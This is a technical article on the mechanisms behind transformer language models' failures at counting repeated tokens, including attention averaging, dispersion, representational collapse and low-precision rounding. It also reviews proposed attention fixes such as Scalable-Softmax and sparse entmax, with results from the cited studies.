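Length alone is unlikely to be the cause, because both models did well on longer inputs whose parts were distinct. Dai and Fan gave the models tables that paired words with numbers and asked for the number beside one word. Both answered correctly at every size tested, from 50 to 1,000 entries.

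When a model copies repetitive text, it has a matching source token at each step but still fails after a few hundred items, so the lack of a recorded total cannot be the whole explanation. The copying experiment is not conclusive by itself, because the model still needs some measure of length to stop correctly. Dai and Fan note that the error could arise while the model reads the sequence, keeps track of its place or decides when to stop. The last-digit test by Barbero and colleagues avoids the need to measure length, since a model can name the final zero without knowing how many ones precede it.

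Copying and counting also fail at different lengths. Gemini 3.7 Flash can copy only about 1.2 times as many items as it can count, but Claude Sonnet 5 can copy five times as many. When Claude Sonnet 5 copies a 400-item sequence, it must therefore have enough information about the length to stop at the right point, even though it usually gives the wrong number when asked to count 100 items.

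## Why an average does not contain a total

An attention head outputs a weighted average of its values. This average can show what share of the input each kind of token makes up, but not how many tokens there are. In "a a b b a c c d a", four of the nine letters are a's. If a head gives every letter the same weight, the a's together receive 4/9 of the weight. Writing the sequence twice doubles the number of a's to eight, but it also doubles the number of letters to 18, so the a's still receive 8/18 = 4/9.

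Unequal weights lead to the same result. In the doubled sequence, every exponential in the softmax formula appears twice both above and below the fraction line, so the twos cancel:

$$\frac{\sum_j 2e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_j 2e^{s_j}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Yehudai and colleagues use this duplication argument to show that a layer without position information cannot count in texts of varying length, although it can compute proportions. Adding layers doesn't help if the model also lacks a causal mask, because each token and its copy leave the layer with the same vector, so the next layer again receives a sequence written twice. Barbero and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole transformer without position encodings or a causal mask.

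A causal mask helps with mixed texts, because it makes tokens at different positions average over different sets of earlier tokens. It doesn't help when all the tokens are identical, since three identical values have the same average as three hundred. Rotary encoding doesn't help either, because it changes only the weights in the average. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small transformers to write the running count at each letter in a row of 50 a's. Models with rotary encoding or no position encoding were right at 2% of positions, even on rows as long as those in training. A model that writes the same number at all 50 positions would also score 2%. With a start token in front of the row, both kinds of model reached 100%.

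The start token helps because it occurs exactly once. With equal attention weights, it receives a share of 1/(n + 1) in a row of n items, which depends on n. A real prompt contains a question and usually a start token, so a language model can compare the row with tokens outside it. The model still has to convert the share into a whole number.

### Two ways to count with attention

In a study that appeared in revised form at the UAI conference in August 2026, Yehudai and colleagues analyze the task of counting how many times the last token of a text occurs in it. They describe two transformers with hand-chosen weights that can do this.

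One way to count tokens is with a histogram. In a vocabulary of four words, each word gets its own direction, so "a" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. For "a a b b a c c d a", an attention head that weights all tokens equally outputs (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), and an MLP picks out the entry for the last token, "a". Yehudai and colleagues write the head's output as a sum, (4, 2, 2, 1), but attention produces the average, so the model also needs the length, 9, to convert 4/9 to 4.

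The histogram needs an embedding dimension $d$ (the number of entries in a token's vector) at least as large as the vocabulary size $m$. Otherwise there are not enough perpendicular directions, and some words' vectors overlap. If $m$ is at least $2d$, some pair of unit vectors has a dot product of at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ in absolute value. With 5,000 entries and 10,000 words, that is about 0.01, so in a text with 2,500 copies of each word in that pair, the count for either word would be off by about 25. This error only occurs when other words are present, so it is unlikely to be the main reason why models miscount a row of identical letters.

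The other construction, CountAttend, works even when there are many more words than dimensions. The last token gives high scores to tokens identical to itself and low scores to the rest. If there are $c$ matching tokens, each gets a weight of about $1/c$. A position marker on the last token lets the model copy that token's weight into a separate entry of the output, and an MLP turns $1/c$ back into $c$. In the nine-letter example, the four a's get 0.25 each, and the MLP has to turn 0.25 into 4.

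The other letters always get a little weight. If matching letters score 2.89 and the others 0, the exponentials are about 18 and 1. The total is 4 × 18 + 5 × 1 = 77, so each "a" gets 18/77 ≈ 0.234. The inverse is 4.28, which still rounds to 4. In a longer text, more letters get a little weight, so the matching score has to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the rounded count correct.

Inverting the weight becomes harder as the count rises, because neighboring counts give ever more similar weights:

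| Count | Weight | Weight for one more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00990 | 0.000099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

To tell 100 from 101, the MLP has to magnify a difference of 0.000099 by a factor of about 10,100, whereas a factor of 20 is enough to tell 4 from 5. Rounding inside the model, which the next section covers, makes such small differences even harder to use.

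An MLP also needs more neurons to cover a wider range of counts. With one layer of neurons that set negative numbers to zero, its output is made of straight segments, and each neuron adds at most one bend. Because $1/x$ is curved, each segment gives the right count only over a limited range.

In their proof, Yehudai and colleagues argue that a segment can cover only about three neighboring counts, and conclude that the number of neurons must grow in proportion to the context length. The three-count limit is wrong for larger counts. For example, the straight line $199.4 - 9{,}900x$, where $x$ is the weight, rounds to the right answer for every count from 91 to 109. Near a count of $c$, a segment can cover roughly $2\sqrt{c}$ counts, so the number of neurons needs to grow only with the square root of the context length. That number still grows without limit, so no fixed-size MLP of this kind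 can invert the weight at every length.

### Other ways to get a number from a share

A model can avoid the steep inversion by giving nearly all of its attention to a marker token. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal et al., 2026) analyzes this method in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. If the marker gets γ times as much weight as each item, then $n$ items together receive $n/(n+\gamma)$ of the attention. When γ is much larger than $n$, this is close to $n/\gamma$, so each item adds nearly the same amount. With γ = 30,000, 100 items receive 100/30,100. Multiplying by 30,000 gives 99.67, which rounds to 100.

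To keep the method's error below one half, γ has to grow with the square of the maximum length, and the final step has to magnify the result by a similar factor. Shaffy and colleagues prove that the model's vectors must then grow in proportion to the maximum length. The difficulty in this model comes from softmax, which divides by the total weight. If attention added up the values without that division, the same small model could count exactly with parameters that don't depend on length.

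Transformers can also undo that division. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer with an extra term equal to $1/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the exponentials for the original tokens. With this term, an MLP can recover the undivided sums.

A model doesn't need totals to compare counts. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers without position encodings can check any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, provided the text has a single end marker. For example, a model can check whether a text has no more b's than the square of its number of a's. With three a's, eight b's and the marker, the shares are 3/12, 8/12 and 1/12. To square the share of a's, a layer writes 3/12 at every "a" and zero elsewhere, then averages again, which gives 9/144. Writing 8/12 at the marker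 and zero elsewhere, then averaging, gives 8/144. Since 9/144 is larger than 8/144, the model can answer yes without computing 9 or 8.

A model can check a particular total in the same way. A text contains exactly 100 a's if their share is 100 times the marker's share. To name an unknown total, the model needs such a test for every possible answer. Shaffy and colleagues analyze a similar arrangement, with one output vector for each count. The vectors can stay the same size at any length, but the gap between the scores of the best and second-best answers shrinks as the maximum length grows. This arrangement resembles a language model more than one that outputs a single number does, because language models also choose their answer from a list of tokens.

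The transformers that Sälzer and colleagues describe still cannot answer some counting questions. In one version, the heads average equally over the highest-scoring tokens and there are no position encodings. No choice of weights lets this version determine whether the number of a's is even at every input length, though transformers with position encodings can.

### A bound for any transformer of fixed size

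Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the method of counting. Their test case has $N$ copies of one word followed by a final word, which either matches them or doesn't. The two right answers differ by $N$. If the two words have similar vectors, however, a model with limited weights produces similar outputs for both texts, so at least one of its answers must be wrong. The error in the worst case is at least

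$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(HK_1K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $R$ the maximum length of a token's vector. The proof assumes that the value matrices stretch a vector by a factor of at most $K_1$, and that the MLPs are Lipschitz with constant $K_2$, which means that their output changes by at most $K_2$ times as much as their input.

With a fixed dimension, a larger vocabulary crowds the vectors together, so the subtracted term shrinks and the minimum error approaches $N/2$. For realistic sizes, the bound is very weak. With 100,000 words, 1,000 dimensions and $R = 1$, dividing by $m^{1/d}-1$ multiplies the numerator by about 86. If $HK_1K_2$ is only 2 and the model has 32 layers, the subtracted term is about 370 billion, and the bound excludes exact answers only for texts of more than 700 billion items. The proof also concerns confusion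 between two similar words, whereas a model counting identical letters has to distinguish 100 copies of a letter from 101 copies of the same letter.

Finding how often the most frequent word in a text occurs is harder, because the model has to keep track of every word. Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit on one-layer transformers for this task that holds however large the weights are. The product of the number of heads, the dimension and the number of bits per stored number must grow at least in proportion to the vocabulary size or the text length, whichever is smaller. The proof treats attention as a channel between two people who each hold half the text and must find out whether any word appears in both halves. The proof doesn't extend to models with more layers, which can spread the information over many token positions.

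### What small transformers learn

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, on texts of 50, 100 or 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512 words. They divided each model's average error by the expected count, because a larger vocabulary makes each word rarer, which shrinks the raw error. This relative error grew steadily with the vocabulary. Once the vocabulary was sufficiently larger than the dimension, the models did no better than guessing the average count every time. More dimensions, layers or heads delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

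These results fit the histogram theory, although the theory alone would suggest a sharper change where the vocabulary size passes the dimension. The short training may also have contributed. Each model saw about 1.5 million texts, while Chang and Bisk's models saw at least 10 million.

Yehudai and colleagues then tested models trained on texts of 50 tokens with texts of up to 400. Errors rose steeply as soon as the texts were longer than those in training. These models used a separate learned vector for each position, and the vectors beyond position 50 had received no training, which alone could have caused the failure. The models also failed on new words, whose vectors were untrained, but they could handle new words when the researchers used fixed random vectors instead.

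Chang and Bisk avoided the problem of untrained positions by numbering the positions in each training sequence from a random starting point. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, trained them on up to 50 items, and usually tested them on 51 to 100. A model also has to know the number words above 50, so in one experiment they added the list of numbers up to 100 to the training data. The models learned to recite the list but still got every count above 50 wrong.

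In another version, a number came before the row and the model had to continue counting from it. After "45", for example, the first "a" is 46 and the fiftieth is 95. This way, the model could learn to write every number up to 100 without seeing more than 50 items.

Two further tasks tested other parts of counting. In one, the models had to give the count's remainder after division by ten, so there were only ten possible answers. In the other, they had to keep separate counts for ten letters, each of which appeared at most ten times. The table shows the best accuracy from five training runs, measured on sequences longer than those in training.

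| Model | Start from a given number | Remainder | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Transformer, sinusoidal | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, learned vectors | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, rotary | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| Transformer, position in one entry | 84% | 12% | 98% |
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
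| S4 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Mamba | 98% | 17% | 97% |
| RWKV | 94% | 13% | 100% |

In these results, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, an older recurrent design, had one layer each, and all the other models had four.

No position encoding was best on every task. On the remainder task, the transformers with sinusoidal or learned encodings found the first token and calculated the distance from it, so they measured the row's length instead of adding up items. Rotary encoding failed on this task because the row had no distinct token at the start. It also did poorly at keeping separate counts, probably because it ties attention to distance even when only the letter's identity matters.

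Rotary encoding did best when counting started from a given number, but its accuracy fell sharply in tests that went far beyond the training range. A rotary model trained on up to 50 items was 99% accurate in tests up to 100, but only 22% accurate in tests up to 200. After training on up to 25 items, accuracy was 31% in tests up to 100 and 11% in tests up to 200. Chang and Bisk know of no general method that a transformer could have learned for this task, and they doubt that the rotary model found one.

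Results also depend on luck. On the same task, the median run with learned position vectors reached 27%, while the best reached 52%. These differences come from training, since runs of the same design can express the same solutions.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state vector after each. It can count by applying the same update for every item, without averaging over the whole row. S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs whose simpler updates speed up training by letting much of the work run in parallel. Chang and Bisk suspect that this simplification explains why the newer designs count less reliably than the older networks.

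Comparisons between counts seem easier to learn than the counts themselves. Sälzer and colleagues trained transformers without position encodings to decide whether the number of b's in a text was at most the number of a's raised to a power from 1 to 5. After training on texts of up to 500 letters, the models were at least 99% accurate on new texts of similar length and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. The correct answer was yes for half the test texts, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate.

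### Tests on pretrained models

Yehudai and colleagues also tested four open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Phi 3.5 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They gave the models arrays of 5 to 30 numbers, drawn from a set of two, four or eight distinct numbers, and asked how many times one of them appeared. The models had to answer immediately. Errors grew rapidly with array length for Llama and Gemma, and much more slowly for Qwen and Phi.

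Yehudai and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because Qwen's contained much code and mathematics, while Phi's was largely synthetic reasoning exercises. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and each data point is based on only ten arrays.

The averaging argument can't fully explain these errors. The prompt stated the length of each array, so a model could have multiplied the share of matching numbers by the length. A shortage of directions is also an unlikely cause, because each array had at most eight different numbers. The models may have failed to select the right items, to combine the share with the length, or to use either method.

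Letting Gemma 2 work step by step didn't solve the problem, and its errors still grew with length. Sometimes it wrote a short program and then made up the output, since it couldn't run code. For an array of 25 numbers, it gave 10 as the program's result when the right answer was 11. In another case, it went through an array of 20 numbers one by one but added a "2" that wasn't there, so it answered 7 instead of 6.

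### Why the theorems do not predict where models fail

These theorems don't predict the length at which a particular deployed model loses count. Most of them describe how some quantity must grow with length, and a large model can have enough of that quantity for sequences far longer than those it miscounts. Yehudai and colleagues' version of CountAttend, for instance, needs four neurons per possible count. Even Chang and Bisk's small transformers have 4,096 neurons in each MLP, which would be enough for counts up to 1,024, yet the median model that Dai and Fan tested lost count at 50.

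The theorems also don't account for the effect of changing the symbol or the separator. In a proof about averages, a comma and a section sign differ only if they change the number of tokens, but swapping one for the other can cut a model's capacity by three quarters.

Another line of theory addresses what transformers learn, using C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count tokens and compare the results. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that if a task has a C-RASP program, a transformer trained on ever longer inputs will eventually learn a solution that works at all lengths. This guarantee assumes an idealized form of learning and covers models with absolute position encodings or none, whereas most language models use rotary encoding.

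*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive theory of this kind so far. The theory is incomplete because C-RASP can express only linear comparisons of counts, while transformers trained by Sälzer and colleagues also learned comparisons with squares and higher powers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general procedure can compute how long training inputs must be for success on them to guarantee success at every length. This length can be computed only for restricted kinds of programs, and for some of these it grows exponentially with program size.

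## How each token's influence shrinks as the input grows

The attention weights at a position sum to one, so each token added to the input takes some weight from the others. As the input grows, the weights become more equal, an effect researchers call dispersion.

How quickly this happens depends on how far apart the attention scores are. A token gets the most weight when every other token scores as far below it as possible. If the scores differ by at most δ, no token in an input of $n$ tokens can get more than

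$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

For δ = 10, the exponential of the highest score is about 22,000 times that of the lowest. This is enough for a head to focus almost entirely on one token among a thousand, but not among a million:

| Tokens | Largest possible weight for δ = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

For a token to keep half of the weight, the gap δ between its score and the other scores must be at least $\ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. The required gap therefore grows with the logarithm of the length.

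### Why softmax has to disperse

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a slightly looser limit from both sides. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie between two fixed numbers that are δ apart, and that softmax divides the scores by a fixed temperature θ above zero. (This temperature acts inside attention and is separate from the one that controls how a model picks its next token.) Every weight then satisfies

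$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Both limits shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so no token can hold on to its weight as the input grows.

A second theorem shows that in transformers with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, attention scores stay within a fixed range however long the input is. Without this limit, a model could keep widening its scores, and the lemma would matter little. The limit holds because a finite set of tokens gives a finite set of starting vectors, attention only averages vectors, and a continuous MLP keeps a bounded region bounded. The vectors therefore stay within a fixed region, and so the scores are bounded too. The theorem covers only heads that attend to the whole input rather than a local window, and it excludes hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score.

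Under the theorem, every such head eventually disperses, but the length at which this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two Google models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across heads in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At 5.7, no token in a 4,000-token input can get more than about 7% of the weight. The largest values of δ were 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. A δ of 14.8 would still allow one token to get 72% of the weight among a million tokens, and a δ of 32.7 would allow sharp focus at any length in practical use. A few heads may therefore stay sharp at lengths where most cannot.

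In a small experiment, the same researchers trained a single attention head, with MLPs before and after it, to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was 98.6% accurate on sets of 16 and 89.7% on sets of 128, but only 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The head's attention weights were sharp on small sets and spread out as the sets grew.

To measure dispersion in a full model, they asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list and recorded the entropy of the attention heads in its first layer. Entropy is $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. It is zero when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. The heads' entropy rose as the list grew. This alone doesn't prove that the heads lost any useful focus, because a head that always spreads its weight evenly has higher entropy on a longer list.

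*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) reports results for a 345-million-parameter model trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. At that length, its mean attention entropy was 4.44, as if each head split its weight equally among 85 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the entropy was 7.07, equivalent to an equal split among about 1,180 tokens. Over the same range, the model's accuracy at finding a single needle fell from 100% to 1%.

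The effect is larger still at a million tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. On one dataset, it chose correctly 95.8% of the time from 500 documents and 0.2% of the time from 10,000. In one of the later layers, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the size of the output barely changed, because the other documents had replaced it in the average. Individual heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model named it, so part of the failure came from the number of competing documents rather than from an inability to recognize the right one.

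These are retrieval tasks, in which one part of the input should get nearly all the weight. Veličković and colleagues call such functions sharp, meaning that the output depends on a fixed number of inputs however many there are. Counting is not sharp, because the output depends on every item. In a sequence of identical items, the model needs to weight the items equally, and it can infer the length from the small share left for a start token or the question. Dispersion therefore preserves the count but shrinks the differences that distinguish one count from the next.

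The effect is also weak at the lengths where counting usually fails. Fifty comma-separated letters take up about a hundred tokens, and at Gemma 2B's average δ, a head can still give one of them up to 75% of its weight. Explaining errors at 50 items therefore requires a mechanism that erases small differences.

### When two inputs end in the same vector

Barbero and colleagues argue that this happens because the final vectors for different counts become too similar, which they call representational collapse. Their theorem compares a sequence of $n$ tokens with the same sequence after its last token has been repeated once. It assumes that all token vectors are bounded and that information about position fades to zero with distance. If $v_n$ and $v^*_{n+1}$ are the last layer's vectors at the end of the two sequences, then for any tolerance ε, however small, there is a length beyond which

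$$\lVert v_n - v^*_{n+1} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

The proof goes through the model one layer at a time. The two sequences are identical up to the $n$-th token, so the causal mask ensures that their vectors are also identical up to that position in every layer. That leaves only the last positions to compare. Both hold the same token, so they enter the first layer with the same vector.

Attention can make the last positions of the two sequences differ in two ways. First, the longer sequence has one more token to average over, but dispersion shrinks that token's weight towards zero. Second, its last position is one step further from everything before it, which can change the scores. The extra step hardly matters for distant tokens, because the information about position has faded. It does matter for nearby tokens, but their number is limited, so their combined weight also shrinks. The two positions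 therefore have nearly equal vectors after attention. The MLP turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, and the same argument then applies to the next layer.

The proof depends on repeating the last token. If one sequence ended in 0 and the other in 1, the residual stream would carry that difference to the last layer. An extra item in a comma-separated row adds two tokens, but the argument still works because both rows end in the same letter and the two tokens' combined share of attention also shrinks toward zero as the input grows.

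The condition on position is more doubtful. With rotary encoding, attention scores may tend to shrink with distance, but the rotations continue at any distance, so positional information need not fade to zero.

Barbero and colleagues show that the condition matters. Suppose the scores along a sequence alternate between 1 and 0, and a shift by one position swaps them. The two sets of weights then differ by a total of $2(e-1)/(e+1) \approx 0.92$ at any length, where 2 would mean no overlap. A suitable position encoding might therefore prevent the collapse. But it wouldn't help in the first layer if the items are identical, because different weights on equal values still give the same average.

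They then measured the effect in Gemma 7B, which uses rotary encoding. They asked the model how many ones a row contained, added one more 1 to the row, and compared the last layer's vectors for the two prompts. At about 50 digits, the difference was already close to machine precision, the smallest difference that the number format can represent. When the earlier digits were random and only the end differed, by a single or a double 1, the vectors stayed apart for longer but still drew closer as the row grew. (Adding commas to a row of ones also kept them apart.)

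If the final vectors for two counts are identical, the model gives the same answer for both, and at least one answer is wrong. The measurement makes this plausible for Gemma 7B at around 50 items, which is also the median counting capacity in Dai and Fan's survey. The match is probably a coincidence, since capacities vary so widely. A model that can count several hundred items must represent neighboring counts differently well beyond 50.

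### What 16-bit numbers can hold

Two vectors can be very similar and still differ enough for the unembedding to assign them different numbers. Whether they differ enough depends partly on rounding. Language models often run in bf16, which stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the power of two, and seven hold the digits, which allows 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next.

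Suppose a model stored a count $c$ only as the number $1/c$, the weight of one item when all items share the attention equally. Between 1/256 and 1/128, neighboring bf16 values are 1/32,768 apart, or about 0.0000305. The difference between 1/180 and 1/181 is slightly larger than this, and the difference between 1/181 and 1/182 is slightly smaller. Up to about 180, neighboring counts are therefore always distinct after rounding. From 181 they can coincide, and the first pair that does is 190 and 191:

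| Count | 1/count | Nearest bf16 value |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.005556 | 0.005554 |
| 181 | 0.005525 | 0.005524 |
| 190 | 0.005263 | 0.005249 |
| 191 | 0.005236 | 0.005249 |

Near 500, about four neighboring counts share each value. No later layer can tell them apart, because the information is gone.

This is an illustration, not a predicted limit. If the model stored the count instead of its inverse, bf16 would represent every whole number up to 256 exactly. Real models also spread a count over many of a vector's thousands of entries. Several coarse numbers can together represent a precise one, just as three digits with ten possible values each can represent a thousand numbers.

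Rounding nevertheless makes collapse a practical problem. A model with unlimited precision could in principle magnify any difference, but in bf16, a difference smaller than the gap between neighboring values disappears when the model stores the result. Barbero and colleagues expect the problem to appear earlier in quantized models, which store numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory.

The number format alone can't account for the capacities that researchers have measured. Changing only the separator can cut a model's capacity severalfold, and there is no reason to think this changes the precision of its arithmetic. Rounding can erase differences below a certain size, but the size of a difference before rounding depends on how the model represents the items.

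### Mixed sequences are harder, not easier

If representational collapse causes the counting failure, then breaking up long runs of identical tokens with other tokens should help, just as random digits kept Gemma 7B's vectors apart for longer. Researchers can test this by comparing counts on inputs with and without the added tokens.

Dai and Fan's results with mixed sequences suggest otherwise. When they gave these sequences to six open models, immediate answers were right only 10% to 48% of the time. They varied the number of targets and the total length independently, and kept both within the range in which each model counted identical items reliably.

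Dispersion doesn't explain these errors well either, because the sequences were short. Suppose a sequence has 10 targets and 30 distractors, and a head scores each target 5.7 higher than each distractor, the average spread in Gemma 2B. The distractors together then get 1% of the weight, which barely changes the average. If the six models can produce similar gaps, they have enough contrast to separate targets from distractors. They may not use it to do so, or they may lose the result later. The second possibility is plausible because probes could often read the count from the models' internal vectors to within one item.

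The comparison doesn't show that repetition is harmless, because the added work of selecting items could outweigh any benefit from breaking up the runs. When models had to count every item, Hou and colleagues found a slight advantage for varied lists, which is consistent with a limited role for collapse. Both experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that collapse alone sets the limit.

### Sharpening attention

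Most proposed fixes for dispersion multiply the scores by a larger factor when the input is long. This widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring tokens keep more of the weight.

Veličković and colleagues set each attention head's temperature based on the entropy of its weights, a method they call adaptive temperature. When the weights are spread out, they divide the scores by a temperature below one. A temperature of 0.5, for example, turns a gap of 5 between two scores into a gap of 10. They never use the method to spread the weights out more.

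Adjusting the temperature without retraining raised the small maximum-finding model's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. These gains are statistically reliable but small. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but this lowers accuracy when the wrong item scores highest, which happens more often in larger sets.

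Applying the same formula to Gemma 2B after training did not work well, because a number in its test problems often spans several tokens and attention has to cover all of them. Fine-tuning the model with adaptive temperature gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, but worse results on a few with very long inputs, including two sorting methods. Adaptive temperature requires a second softmax calculation, and its inventors describe it as an ad hoc fix to which their theorem still applies.

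A simpler approach uses only the length. In Nakanishi (2025), *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, each score is multiplied by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{(s \ln n) z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s \ln n) z_j}} = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment, using a model with 162 million parameters that learned a separate multiplier for each input length up to 1,024. The learned values followed a logarithmic curve, which matches the earlier calculation that the gap has to grow with $\ln n$ for one token to keep half the weight.

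Whether a head stays focused now depends on a fixed threshold. If the highest score exceeds all the others by more than $1/s$, its weight approaches one as the input grows. If all scores lie within $1/s$ of each other, the weights still disperse. In Nakanishi's illustration, one token scores 3, all others score −2, and $s$ is 0.43, so the gap of 5 is well above the threshold of 2.3:

| Tokens | Weight with softmax | Weight with Scalable-Softmax |
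|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | more than 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | more than 0.999 |

Replacing softmax adds only 144 parameters to the 162-million-parameter model. After training on texts of 1,024 tokens and some fine-tuning, the modified model could find a seven-digit number in texts about ten times as long, while the same model with ordinary softmax failed on texts not much longer than 1,024 tokens. Both had their rotary encoding adjusted for longer texts. Replacing softmax only after pretraining helped much less and made predictions worse on short texts, so existing models can't get the full benefit without retraining.

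Later work supports scaling attention scores by input length. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) compares several position encodings and reports that Scalable-Softmax improved performance on longer texts with almost all of them. *SharpDraft* (2026), a method for speeding up text generation, distinguishes weaker focus caused by a larger number of tokens from weaker focus caused by a smaller contrast between the best-scoring tokens and the rest. Scaling by length compensates for the number of tokens, but if the model can no longer distinguish the relevant token from similar ones, larger scores only concentrate attention further on the wrong tokens.

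### Tests from 2026

Hu and colleagues applied a mild form of logarithmic scaling to their 345-million-parameter model without retraining it. They left queries within the training length of 8,192 tokens unchanged and multiplied each later query by $1 + 0.1 \ln(p/8192)$, where $p$ is its position. This increased the scores at 64,000 tokens by only about 21%, but it halved the growth in entropy.

They tested the model on three tasks: finding one needle, finding the right needle among several similar ones, and tracking a value through a chain of variable assignments. The table shows the percentage of exact answers without and with the scaling. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers gave it the correct earlier tokens of each answer as it predicted the next one.

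| Input length | One needle | Several needles | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 99 → 100 | 92 → 98 | 17 → 19 |
| 32K | 75 → 100 | 4 → 97 | 5 → 18 |
| 64K | 1 → 100 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 21 |
| 128K | 0 → 98 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 6 |

Such a small change restored retrieval so fully that dispersion must have been a large part of the problem. Variable tracking recovered much less, with 54% accuracy at the training length and far lower accuracy at longer lengths. Tracking requires the model to combine several facts from different places, so it is closer to aggregation than finding a needle is.

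The same study shows that steady entropy is not enough for reliable retrieval. Native Sparse Attention, in which each query attends to a fixed number of text blocks, had nearly as stable an entropy as the best model tested, but it found a single needle only 25% of the time at 32,000 tokens because it rarely ranked the needle's block first. HiLS, which some of the study's researchers had developed, also uses a fixed number of blocks. It ranked the needle's block well and found 99% of single needles at 512,000 tokens.

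Gollapudi and colleagues combined logarithmic scaling with a filter that lets only some documents take part in attention in the middle layers. At a million tokens, this raised the share of queries for which the model named the right document from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional search model built from the same base model scored 20.2%, but the language model had reached 95.8% with 500 documents. Reducing dispersion closed most of the gap with conventional search, and the remaining errors reflect how hard it is to choose among so many similar documents.

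None of these experiments tested repeated-token counting, and it is unclear whether sharper attention would help with it. Multiplying the scores of identical items by any factor leaves them equal, so they still get equal weights. Scaling can change only the balance between the items and other tokens, such as a start token, and it could even remove useful information. Suppose a start token outscores the items by exactly $1/s$. With ordinary softmax, its weight would fall as the row grew, and the model could use that to estimate the length. With Scalable-Softmax, it gets $n/(2n-1)$ of the weight, which is about one half at every length. This stability helps a head find a single relevant token in a long input, but it means the weight no longer indicates how long the row is.

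### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight

Softmax gives every token some weight, however low its score, and in a long input these small weights add up. α-entmax is an alternative that sets the weights of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i = \big[(\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets replace negative numbers with zero, and the threshold τ makes the weights sum to one. The setting α controls how readily weights become zero. As α approaches one, the function approaches ordinary softmax.

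When α = 2, three tokens with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 give a threshold of 1.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding another thousand tokens with a score of 0 would not change these weights. With softmax, adding them would reduce the first token's weight from 0.57 to below 0.01.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove that sparse attention can prevent both dispersion and representational collapse, provided that only a few tokens get any weight. They also found that with a fixed setting, the model can ignore too many tokens in long inputs. Their version, ASEntmax, therefore scales the attention scores by a factor that depends on the input's length and content, and each head learns how to adjust that factor.

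They compared the methods in small transformers trained on sequences of 64 tokens and language models with 420 million parameters trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent on much longer inputs. In associative recall, the model must return the values for given keys.

| Attention | Associative recall, 65,536 tokens | Sorting, 256 tokens | One needle, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
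| Softmax | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 26.7 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| α-entmax | 9.3 | 57.8 | 1.2 |
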